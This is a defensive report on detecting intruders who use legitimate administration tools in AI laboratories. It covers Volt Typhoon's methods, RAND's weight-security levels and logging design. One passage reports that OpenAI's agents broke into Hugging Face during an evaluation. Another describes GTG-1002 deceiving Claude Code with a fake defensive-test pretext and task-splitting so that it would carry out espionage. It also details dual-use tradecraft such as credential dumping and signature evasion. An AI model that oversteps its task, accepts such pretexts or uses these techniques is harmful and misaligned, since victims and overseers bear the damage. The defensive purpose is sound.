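# Detecting intruders who use only legitimate administration tools in AI laboratories

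## How intruders work with the tools administrators use

Living off the land means carrying out a computer intrusion with tools already present or trusted in the victim's systems, instead of with custom malware. The intruder logs in with a real account, opens the command line an administrator would open, and copies files with a program the company installed. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) described the practice in a guide it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partner agencies from four other countries. Intruders like the practice partly because they don't have to develop anything, and partly because defenders are less likely to detect or block tools they already trust.

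Intruders who use administrators' tools are hard to detect in AI laboratories because many people and programs there do nearly the same things for legitimate reasons. Researchers hold broad access, and AI agents (AI models that run commands and use tools over many steps to finish a task) run commands all day. A laboratory's most valuable property is its model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

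### What the intruder uses

An administration tool is any program for managing systems, whether built into the operating system, open-source or commercial. On Windows, the built-in tools include `ntdsutil`, which maintains the database of user accounts, `netsh`, which changes network settings, and `wmic`, which queries machines and starts programs on them. If intruders are known to abuse a built-in tool, security staff call it a LOLBin, short for "living off the land binary".

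PowerShell, Bash and Python are harder to judge because each is a trusted program that runs whatever code the user gives it. If a log records only the program's name, an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about what the code did.

Remote-management software lets a help desk see and control a machine from elsewhere, or an IT team patch thousands of machines at once. CISA points out that these products need high privileges to work and can run commands on every machine they manage, including the most sensitive servers. Intruders have also used the remote shell in a victim's security software.

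Some intruders also bring open-source or free utilities that administrators commonly download, such as the file-transfer program WinSCP. This gives defenders a small advantage that they don't have with PowerShell, because a company that has never approved WinSCP can treat its arrival as suspicious.

Intruders also need a valid account, because most of these tools are of little use without one. For example, `ntdsutil` will not copy the account database for a user who lacks the rights. Intruders buy passwords, guess them, trick people into typing them on fake login pages, or find them stored on a machine they have already entered.

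Public catalogues list programs that intruders can abuse. LOLBAS covers Windows binaries, scripts and libraries, GTFOBins covers Unix programs, LOOBins covers macOS programs, and LOLDrivers covers Windows drivers. They are useful checklists, but the use of a listed program is not evidence of an intrusion. GTFOBins includes Python, `tar` and `ssh`, and a detector that flagged every use of them would raise alarms constantly on a research network.

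### The machines and the records they leave

A laboratory trains models on a compute cluster, a large group of machines that share a network and work on the same jobs. A job scheduler takes the researchers' requests, queues them and assigns machines. Kubernetes chooses a machine for each container (a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs) and restarts containers that fail. Administrators control it with a command-line program, `kubectl`. Laboratories often keep large files, such as model weights, in object storage, a service that stores each file under a name and delivers it over the network to anyone with the right credentials.

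Much of the activity on such a system comes from service accounts, identities used by software rather than people. CISA warns that these accounts often have more privileges than they need and lack multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Both weaknesses make the accounts attractive to steal.

Telemetry is the set of records that computers, networks and cloud services send to defenders. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine, records activity such as which program started which other program, and raises alerts. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects records from many sources in a central store and runs detection rules over them. An alert is a notice that something in those records deserves a look, though many alerts turn out to be about harmless activity.

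### Volt Typhoon, stage by stage

The standard example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that U.S. agencies attribute to the Chinese state. CISA's February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, confirms that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis. They found signs of access going back at least five years in some victims' networks. The stages below draw on several of those intrusions.

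The group usually got in by ordinary hacking, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing device such as an unpatched firewall. Afterwards it connected through the victim's VPN, the encrypted link that staff use to reach the office network from outside, so its sessions resembled those of an employee working from home.

**Discovery.** The intruders ran short built-in commands such as `whoami`, `systeminfo` and `net user` to learn what system they were on and who else had accounts. In one incident, they used PowerShell to extract successful logins from a server's security log and save them to a file. A technician looking into a locked account might run much the same query. In another incident, they tried to use a network scanner that the victim's administrators had installed.

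**Credential theft.** A Windows network keeps its accounts and scrambled passwords in a database file named `NTDS.dit`, on a server called a domain controller. Windows locks that file while the server runs, so the group used the built-in `vssadmin` to take a snapshot of the disk and `ntdsutil` to copy the database from it. They then took the copy away to crack the passwords offline. Backup software also takes disk snapshots, and administrators run `ntdsutil` for maintenance. This is still probably the easiest stage to catch, because few people have a reason to put a copy of the account database in a temporary folder, and CISA lists the numbered Windows events that record it.

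For **lateral movement**, or moving from one compromised machine or account to others, the intruders relied mainly on Remote Desktop (RDP), the Windows feature for using another computer remotely. At one water utility, they used administrator credentials to move to a file server, a domain controller and two management servers over nine months. On one of these, they listed the saved connections in PuTTY, a remote-login program. The list included water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. An administrator doing routine maintenance would open many of the same sessions.

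**Collection and exfiltration.** Exfiltration is moving stolen data out of the organisation. In one case the group packed diagrams of control equipment from a file server into zip archives and probably sent them out over SMB, the protocol behind Windows shared drives. Engineers also make zip files to send drawings to contractors, and every save to a shared drive uses SMB.

Once the group had working accounts, it did very little except return for fresh passwords. At one victim, it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years. It also studied how staff behaved, and CISA believes that in some cases it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts about unusual activity.

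Volt Typhoon used more than legitimate administration tools. The group used exploits to get in, and investigators also found the password-stealing program Mimikatz and, on some servers, a planted proxy that carried the group's commands. These gave defenders conventional signs of intrusion to look for, at least in those cases.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a much faster intrusion that used only legitimate programs. A criminal group persuaded an employee of a U.S. law firm to grant access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. Less than three minutes later, the intruder had downloaded and started WinSCP. The firewall blocked the connection, so the intruder switched to Google Drive and was moving files there about four minutes after first gaining access. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the copying was complete. A detector that needed a day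 of data would have been too slow to stop it.

Both examples come mostly from office networks running Windows, whereas AI clusters typically run Linux, often in a cloud. The same stages apply there, but with different tools. Of the entries in the table below, CISA documents the abuse of SSH (encrypted remote login), Python, `curl`, cloud command lines and the metadata service. The other entries are illustrations.

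| Stage | Ordinary tool on a cluster or in a cloud account | Harmless task that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | SSH login with a stolen key | A researcher connects from a new laptop |
| Discovery | `kubectl` or scheduler commands that list jobs and machines | Someone wants to know why a job is stuck |
| Credential theft | A request to the cloud's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs on a machine | A training job fetches its storage credentials |
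| Lateral movement | SSH from one machine to the next | An engineer checks a failed machine |
| Collection | A Python script that gathers files in one folder | A researcher prepares a saved model for testing |
| Exfiltration | `curl` or the cloud provider's command line | A scheduled copy to a second storage site |

### How common it is

The available figures come from companies that sell security products or incident response, and each company counts something different. CrowdStrike, which sells EDR, classed 82% of its 2025 detections as malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. One intrusion can produce many detections, so a closer measure is the share of intrusions in which a person worked directly inside the victim's systems and used no malware. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2025) put that share at 81%. The data covered the year ending in June 2025, according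 to SiliconANGLE (2025). CrowdStrike has since added automated attacks to its count, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so the newer edition's figures are not comparable.

*Nowhere, man* (2026), from Sophos, which sells managed detection and incident response, covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Compromised identity was the root cause in 67% of them. Intruders used Remote Desktop inside the network in 66%, down from the 89% that IT-Online reported for Sophos's cases from the first half of 2024. AnyDesk was the most abused commercial remote-access program and WinRAR the most abused archiver. Sophos also found heavy use of Impacket, an open-source toolkit that runs on Python, and recommends blocking Python wherever an organisation does not need it, at least on workstations where nobody writes software.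 This is sensible advice for organisations that do not develop software, but an AI laboratory can hardly follow it.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, attributes 9% of the 2025 investigations with a known entry route to stolen credentials, down from 16% a year earlier, and 32% to software exploits. These figures differ from Sophos's partly because Sophos counts phishing and password guessing as identity failures, while Mandiant lists phishing separately and uses a narrower category for stolen credentials. The two firms' clients also differ. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of Sophos's cases, whereas Mandiant's largest group of cases came from the high-tech sector. Mandiant's figures are probably the better guide for an AI laboratory, so a laboratory should not assume that an intruder will start with a stolen password.

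Intruders who use an exploit to get in may then work with legitimate tools, as Volt Typhoon did. Mandiant reports that both criminals and spies continue to abuse built-in functions and legitimate tools after they enter. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days between entry and detection across all cases, but 122 days for espionage.

None of these figures isolates intrusions that used legitimate tools from start to finish. They do support the weaker claim that a defender who looks only for malware will miss much of what intruders now do, and that claim is enough to plan on.

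### Why defenders miss it

The joint guide draws on incident response and on red-team exercises, in which government testers attack a network to see whether its defenders notice. CISA says the defenders rarely noticed. The agencies attribute these failures to four weaknesses, which they found even in organisations that follow good practice.

Security staff often work apart from the IT department, so they do not know what each administrator is supposed to be doing in a given week and cannot tell which activity is normal. In a large organisation, it can take months to settle whether an odd event was an intrusion, and the intruder spreads in the meantime.

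Defenders also depend on EDR that nobody has adjusted to the local network, and on fixed indicators such as file names or known command lines. EDR vendors may assume that built-in programs are safe, or administrators may ask for exceptions so that the software does not block their work. CISA's testers regularly found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft utility that runs programs on other machines. Fixed indicators fail when the same command can be written in different ways. The command that copies the Windows account database contains `activate instance ntds`, but `ntdsutil` also accepts `ac i ntds`, so a rule that looks for the long form will miss the short one.

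Many organisations keep the default logging settings, which leave out much of the detail needed to tell an intruder from an administrator. Some vendors charge extra for logs that include this detail.

Finally, malicious events are rare among a great many harmless ones. Service accounts and vulnerability scanners constantly perform privileged actions that look suspicious, and these overwhelm analysts unless someone has sorted them beforehand. AI agents are making this worse. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) reports that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for the company's analysts to examine as manual activity does.

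Defenders search their records in two main ways. First, they write rules, which are fixed conditions that raise an alert. A signature rule matches a known pattern of misuse, such as the `ntdsutil` command above, while a policy rule matches activity that should never occur under local policy, such as copying the account database anywhere except to the backup system. Second, they build a behavioural baseline, a model of what a user, machine or service normally does, and score new activity against it. An administrator who copies the database for the first time in two years would stand out even if no rule covered the command. Intruders can reword the command to avoid a signature, and they can work during office hours to look normal.

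## What AI laboratories have to protect, and from whom

How long a defender has to notice an intruder depends on what the intruder wants. Volt Typhoon, which was apparently preparing for a future crisis, had to keep its access for years, and each return gave its victims another chance to notice it. An intruder who wants a model's weights can leave for good after copying them once.

### Why weights are an unusual target

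The standard study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the U.S. research organisation RAND (2024). RAND concentrated on weights because they hold the result of a laboratory's spending on computing power, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs very little by comparison, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) by RAND's estimate. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, but RAND thinks someone with the weights might be able to work it out.

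A company can't recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

A thief can also use a model with fewer restrictions than a paying customer can. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of a model's safeguards are in the weights or in parts closely tied to them, so a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

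Model weights are hard to isolate because the laboratory uses them all day. RAND considered five settings where a model needs protection: training, research, the laboratory's internal use, its public online service, and customers' own premises. On a large cluster, many machines load the same weights at once, and researchers may also copy them to another server for an experiment. An intruder can look for the least protected copy, and the program they use to read it may look just like a job loading a model.

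A model's size helps defenders somewhat. RAND notes that some frontier models (those that match or exceed the best of their time) already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, so copying one creates noticeable traffic. But a terabyte crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and a thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. Intruders in Mandiant's espionage cases typically went unnoticed for months, far longer than the copy would take. To prevent a theft, the laboratory has to notice the intruder's preparations, interrupt the copy, or limit outgoing traffic so tightly that the copy takes months.

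Some intruders would still want to stay inside the network. A state that has stolen one model may want the next one, and anyone who plans to poison training data or sabotage research needs time there. Methods that catch slow intruders are therefore useful, but a laboratory can't rely on them alone.

### RAND's grades of attacker and protection

RAND drew on 32 interviews, many of them with security staff and other senior people at frontier AI companies, to list 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It sorted them into nine categories, which range from compromised credentials to physical access, with a military takeover of the data centre at the extreme. An intruder who works with legitimate tools is most likely to start in one of three categories:

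- **Compromised credentials.** The intruder steals or guesses a login, or expands the privileges of an account that already works.
- **Routes around the main security system.** Someone has configured a system wrongly, or has left a less secure copy of the weights somewhere.
- **Human intelligence.** The attacker bribes or threatens an employee, or trains a candidate to apply for a sensitive job.

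RAND mentions living off the land under a different category, running unauthorised code. Its example, a technique that strings together fragments of code already in a program's memory, is much narrower than what CISA means by the term. A security team that plans detection from RAND's list should therefore cover several categories.

RAND graded attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

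| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | A record of every sensitive interaction, in storage that accepts new entries but no edits; control of copies of the weights across the network |
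| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | People who review samples of sensitive interactions; software that looks for anomalies; frequent checks for compromised systems |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | An alert for any communication outside a small set of understood behaviours; logs that hardware protects from editing |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new monitoring in RAND's overview, which adds stricter isolation instead |

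RAND's definition of a "sensitive interaction" includes direct access to model weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to any setting that affects their security. This broad definition is useful for detecting intruders who use administration tools, because they may change a permission days before they touch a weight file.

RAND's defences begin to address these intruders properly at SL3. Someone with a stolen login and a valid session is in much the same position as a dishonest employee. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that an attacker may already have unexpected access, and notes that measures against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as them.

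Anomaly detection at SL3 covers sudden jumps in traffic, changed traffic patterns, unusually long connections and more model output than a person could read. For queries to the model, RAND wants the software to add up each user's activity over many small sessions, to catch a thief who works slowly, and all users' activity at a given time, to catch an attacker who spreads the work over many fake accounts. Most of these signals come from the connections through which people use the model, so they would reveal little about an intruder who is still reading configuration files on an administrator's machine.

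At SL4, RAND requires software to match every communication with the weight store to one of a few known uses and raise an alert for anything else. An analyst then either adds the new behaviour to the permitted set or declares a breach. This is closer to a broad policy rule than to a behavioural baseline, because even familiar activity is allowed only after someone has understood and approved it. It can work because SL4 also isolates the weight store and leaves it few connections. RAND accepts that the method may not be feasible for all of a laboratory's systems. On a research cluster where people and agents try new things every hour, analysts would probably spend most of their time approving exceptions.

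At SL4, RAND also recommends that staff with sensitive access use machines such as Chromebooks, which can do much less than an ordinary computer. The main purpose is to give attackers fewer flaws to exploit, but these machines also produce less background activity, so the security team has time to investigate anything unexpected.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND's own SL3 benchmark lets 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Such caps make detection easier because a copy made by anyone outside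 the permitted 20 deserves an alert, without any need to calculate what is normal. However, RAND assigned all these measures to levels by expert judgement, without testing whether they catch the relevant attackers.

### Research ideas are harder to watch

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who steals such methods could save years of work. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker.

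A security team can list the files that hold model weights, but it can't list ideas the same way, because researchers spread them over code, documents, chat messages and their own memories. A valuable idea may fit into a paragraph, which an intruder with a researcher's login can read on the screen. This involves no large transfer to measure, and the only trace may be a record that the account opened a document it was entitled to open. Researchers also read colleagues' code and notes as part of their job, so even an intruder who reads widely may look like a new employee learning the work.

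Much of the danger also does not appear in computer records. The experts in the study rated human intelligence (gathering secrets from people) and other risks outside computing as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can give away a method in a conference talk or a casual conversation without meaning any harm.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend above all that a laboratory divide its information into compartments, so that fewer people and machines hold each idea, and make the divisions stricter from ISL2 upwards. Compartments should also help detection, because an account that opens a document from someone else's project then breaks a rule. But they slow research. At ISL4 and ISL5, the researchers expect wider restrictions on daily work than weight security would require, because so much of that work involves the ideas. A laboratory might reasonably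 choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, although stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

### The first SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, has begun to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used U.S. catalogue of security controls. It is designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

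This draft has little on logging. The NIST catalogue contains a whole family of controls for audit records, and the draft adds nothing to it. The authors deliberately began with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips, and they expect laboratories to adopt most controls from existing high-security standards as well. Their own requirements for detection are scattered through the document:

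- The laboratory measures the data that leaves the systems holding the weights, compares the traffic with an expected profile, and looks for data hidden inside innocent-looking files.
- It continuously checks cryptographic proof that its AI chips are running authorised code, and keeps the results in a log that shows any tampering.
- It monitors employees more closely the more access they have. At the lowest of five levels, this means periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at the highest it means intensive monitoring of how they use restricted systems.
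- It logs everything done by visitors and staff who enter secure areas without the highest clearance, and a cleared employee escorts them throughout.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit outgoing traffic so severely that theft of the model weights would fail "even if attempts go undetected". They would add traffic monitoring as an extra layer of protection.

The rules for running programs may matter more to an intruder who uses only legitimate administration tools. The standard places the weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. It bans interactive coding environments there, so an intruder who reached an enclave would have no Python prompt. A session that offered one would be suspicious no matter who opened it.

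The standard is less strict outside the enclaves, where AI models can write and run experiments on confined machines using code that has not passed the full human review. A laboratory would therefore still have to tell an intruder from an AI agent on the part of its network where most of the improvised work happens. The standard treats a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to it for later versions. It also raises the question of whether privacy law in California and Illinois would permit the employee monitoring it envisages.

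### Four intruders

The table below describes four types of intruder a laboratory might face, based on the attack vectors and cases above. The types are illustrative, and real intrusions will combine them. For instance, a state team may recruit an employee.

| Intruder | Identity used | Tools | What looks normal | First step that differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a stolen login | A researcher's or help-desk worker's account | Remote-support software, a file-transfer program, cloud storage | Someone works from home and downloads files | The account logs in from a device the company never issued, or installs a program it never approved |
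| State team | An administrator's account or a service account, perhaps several over many months | SSH, `kubectl`, the cloud command line and whatever else the administrators have installed | Maintenance during office hours | A person uses a service account by hand, or an administrator's account reads the secrets of a cluster that the administrator does not run |
| Malicious employee | Their own account on their own laptop | The Python scripts and storage programs they use every day | Almost everything, including access to valuable files | The employee opens material unrelated to their project, or moves a permitted copy to an unapproved place |
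| AI agent inside the laboratory | A service account, or the permissions of the person who started it | A command line, Python, `curl` and the cluster's own tools | Hundreds of commands at any hour, with many errors and retries | The agent uses a credential that nobody issued for the task, or contacts a system that the task does not need |

RAND puts criminal groups and malicious employees in the same grade, OC3, because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the defenses overlap only in part. A check for unfamiliar devices may stop a criminal on the first day, but it will not catch an employee who already has access. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google engineer when he copied the company's confidential AI documents.

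Colleagues may notice warning signs that automated monitoring misses. RAND cites a U.S. Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. That figure covers only employees who were caught, and it doesn't show how many harmless colleagues would have aroused the same suspicion. It is still a good reason to give staff an easy way to report concerns and to let the security team combine those reports with its logs.

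State teams have the most control over how they appear, since they can study the staff first, as Volt Typhoon did. Their first departure from normal staff activity may be small, such as a service account running one command from the wrong machine. A laboratory will notice this only if it has recorded which machines each service account should be used from.

Activity at odd hours and bursts of failed commands are weak evidence that something is wrong when the user is an AI agent. It is more useful to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test has no reason to look for cloud credentials. An agent may go beyond its task because an outsider has manipulated it or because doing so helps it reach its own goal. The second happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

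### How GTG-1002 used an AI agent

Outsiders can also bring their own agent. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

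The operators told the model it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test, and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The agent then scanned networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen credentials on internal systems and sorted the data it found by value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people approved the next stage at a few points.

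The group wrote little malware. It relied mostly on open-source tools for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own software mainly connected these tools to the agent. An ordinary company could treat the arrival of such tools as suspicious, as with WinSCP. A laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills runs the same tools regularly, so it would need to know which tests are running on which machines.

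The agent also made mistakes, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Trying invalid credentials can leave failed logins for a defender to find, though an agent can retry much faster than a person. Anthropic's account is based on what it saw of its customers' activity, and it shows more about what the attackers attempted than about which defences detected them.

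The GTG-1002 case complicates RAND's operational capacity grades, which depend partly on how many skilled people an attacker has, because an AI agent can do some of those people's work. A group that would once have ranked as OC2 might now run a longer and more careful operation, although the case doesn't prove this because GTG-1002 had state backing.

### What laboratories claim to stop

Developers' public security commitments correspond roughly to SL3 at most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, while others have made no public security commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the protections it calls ASL-3, which it said were aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically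 target the company.

Other companies had promised less. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo also found that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies' policies were published in 2025 and may have changed since. Nevo co-wrote the two RAND studies and argues for a large government programme, so the essay is better read as informed advocacy than as a neutral survey.

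A commitment also doesn't show what a company has achieved, and the available outside assessments are estimates, not audits. Many of RAND's interviewees believed in 2024 that a wide range of organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly guess that most frontier developers might already be taking the ISL1 and ISL2 steps to protect ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security as uneven across the industry and possibly insufficient against sophisticated attackers. None of these sources assigns a level to a named company, but together they suggest that SL2 is a safer assumption than SL3 for a laboratory that has not shown otherwise.

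Experts agree more about SL5, the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The SL5 Task Force, which worked with security staff from several laboratories, wants a laboratory to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

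## Recording what administrators, services and AI agents do

RAND's lowest security level requires a log of which account accessed the weights and when. But that log looks the same whether the account was used by a researcher or by an intruder with the researcher's password. Defenders also need to know which program made the request, what command started it, which machine it ran on, and which person or AI agent was using the account. Detection rules and behavioural baselines both depend on these details.

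Much of the official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence agency. Its *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, covers what to record and how to protect it. A 2025 companion guide, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, ranks the sources. In the United States, the White House budget director replaced the government's 2021 logging rules in May 2026 with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). The new rules require federal agencies to keep logs that show who performed an operation, where connections came from and went, which items someone read, changed or destroyed, and who gained privileges. CISA followed in August with a reference design. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*,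 CISA wants agencies to ask whether they could use their logs to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards.

### Which records to collect first

The Australian Signals Directorate's ranked list is a starting point for a typical office network. It puts EDR first, cloud platforms eighth, containers ninth and Linux machines thirteenth, so a laboratory that followed it strictly would finish its Windows servers long before it reached its cluster. The 2024 guide also ranks systems by how likely an attacker is to target them and how much damage would follow, starting with critical systems and valuable data. This second ranking suits a laboratory better because it puts first the weight store and everything that can reach it.

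The agencies recommend adding sources gradually. A sensible order for an AI laboratory would be:

1. Sign-ins, because every later record refers to an account. These must include sign-ins by software. Microsoft's cloud identity service, for example, keeps separate logs for people, for programs acting in the background on a person's behalf, and for service accounts. An intruder who steals the token from an open session may produce no new sign-in at all.
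2. Calls to the control plane, the interface through which people and programs administer a cluster or cloud account. The log should include calls that only read information, since an intruder can list every stored secret without changing anything. CISA advises turning on logging even for cloud services that the organisation doesn't use, because intruders may choose those to avoid attention.
3. Reads from weight storage. For Amazon's storage service, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests collecting only errors from the calls that read, copy and list files. A thief with a valid account causes no errors. The same list includes the service's general access logs, which can show successful reads, but a team that worked through the individual calls could easily miss them.
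4. Job submissions, with the name of the person or program that submitted the job, the script, the container image and the machines assigned. None of the directorate's 14 categories covers a cluster's job scheduler, so the laboratory has to add this source itself.
5. SSH sessions, starting with the gateways through which people enter the cluster.
6. Process launches with full command lines, first on administrators' workstations and then across the cluster. The full command for `curl`, for example, may show the file and its destination.
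7. Script contents. A record of `python prepare.py` doesn't show what the file did, and someone may have changed the file before an analyst opens it.
8. Network flows, which are summaries of who connected to whom, when, and how much data moved.

The first four come from a few central systems, so a small team can turn them on quickly. The others need settings or sensors on many machines.

On Linux, the default shell usually saves each user's commands in `.bash_history`, a file that the user can edit. CISA prefers `auditd`, a system-level logging service whose records ordinary users can't change.

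Python is harder to record than PowerShell, which can log the text of the scripts it runs. Python has audit hooks that report events such as opening a file or importing code, but the laboratory has to install a program that listens for them. It can also save a copy of each script with the job that used it. These copies won't include code that an agent types into a running Python session, so the agent's software should record that code.

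Network flow records omit the content of a connection and usually the name of the program that made it. CISA therefore recommends combining them with logs from the machines. Many training clusters also have a separate high-speed network for traffic between AI chips, which ordinary flow sensors may not capture.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends including a session number, a unique machine identifier and a time precise to the millisecond, preferably in Coordinated Universal Time, in each log record so that analysts can connect records from different sources. If two machines' clocks differ by a minute, an analyst may wrongly conclude that a file was transferred before anyone logged in.

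### What each tool leaves behind

| Tool | Record that reveals its use | Fields that matter most | What default settings often leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Script-block log (event 4104) and module log (event 4103) | Script text, account, machine | Most script text, until an administrator turns on both logs |
| SSH | Login log on the receiving machine, plus its system audit log | Key fingerprint, source address, session number | Commands inside the session, and other connections tunnelled through it |
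| `kubectl` | Kubernetes audit log | Account, action, object affected | The entire log on a self-managed cluster, until someone writes an audit policy |
| Cloud command line | The provider's control-plane log | Identity, session, call, source address | Successful reads of stored files |
| File-copy tools such as `scp`, `curl` and WinSCP | Process launches, storage reads and network flows | Full command line, destination, bytes sent | The command line on Windows, and file names that a script supplied |
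| Remote-support software | Process launches, new-service records (events 4697 and 7045) and the product's session log | The outside account or device that connected | Event 4697, and any session log that stays in the vendor's console |

The Windows event numbers come from the Australian Signals Directorate, which also lists the settings needed to record those events. For instance, one setting records a process launch as event 4688, and another adds the command line. The entries for the other tools describe common behaviour, which differs between versions and cloud providers. A security team should run each tool on a test machine and check what reaches the central store. CISA advises repeating these checks because a software update can silently stop events from arriving.

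When an administrator uses `kubectl exec` to open a shell inside a container, the Kubernetes log records who opened it and in which container. Even with a good audit policy, it doesn't record the commands typed there. They are recorded only if a sensor on the machine logs process launches inside containers.

Similarly, when an intruder controls an employee's screen through remote-support software, the machine records the intruder's commands under the employee's account. A portable version of the software may not install a service, in which case Windows logs no service-installation event (4697 or 7045). The software's session log is then the best evidence that someone outside the company was in control, so the laboratory should copy it to its own storage.

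### Keeping the records out of an intruder's reach

Some intruders delete or edit the logs on machines they control. CISA recommends sending records to a separate central store that is "write-once, read-many", meaning that new records can be added and authorised people can read them, but nobody can change them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Stakeholder kit* (2026) repeats the advice. The store should be on its own network, and the cluster's administrators should have no control over it. Otherwise, one stolen administrator account could be enough to copy the weights and erase the evidence.

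The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) recommends sending records to this store before they go to the SIEM. A SIEM reformats records to make them searchable, and if an error in that process damages them, investigators can go back to the originals in the store. The SIEM can then take only the records it needs, which also saves money because vendors usually charge by the amount of data it receives.

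Cryptographic hashes can also reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and even a small edit to the file changes the hash. If each batch of records includes the hash of the previous batch, an analyst can detect a missing or altered batch, unless the intruder could also replace all the later hashes. Vought requires regular hashing at the third of four positive maturity levels, and two separate approvals before anyone retires old logs at the fourth.

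People and agents sometimes put passwords in commands, and a full command-line log will copy them into write-once storage, where nobody can edit them. The laboratory should remove secrets from records before sending them if it can, change any password that gets logged anyway, and limit who can search the logs.

The store protects only the records that reach it, and an intruder with enough privileges can stop the logging program on a machine or change its settings so that it records less. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to watch for systems that stop sending logs. A simple method is to have every machine send a short message each minute and number its records in sequence. Defenders can then see when a machine stops sending messages, or when a gap in the numbers shows that some records never arrived.

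Machines on a large cluster often fail and restart, so most gaps in their logs will be harmless. Comparing two independent sources helps find the others. If a machine sends no process records, network traffic or job updates, it is probably off. But if the scheduler shows a job running there and the network sensors detect an SSH connection, yet the machine has reported no process launches for ten minutes, someone should investigate immediately. They should do the same if the flow records show an SSH connection with no matching login record.

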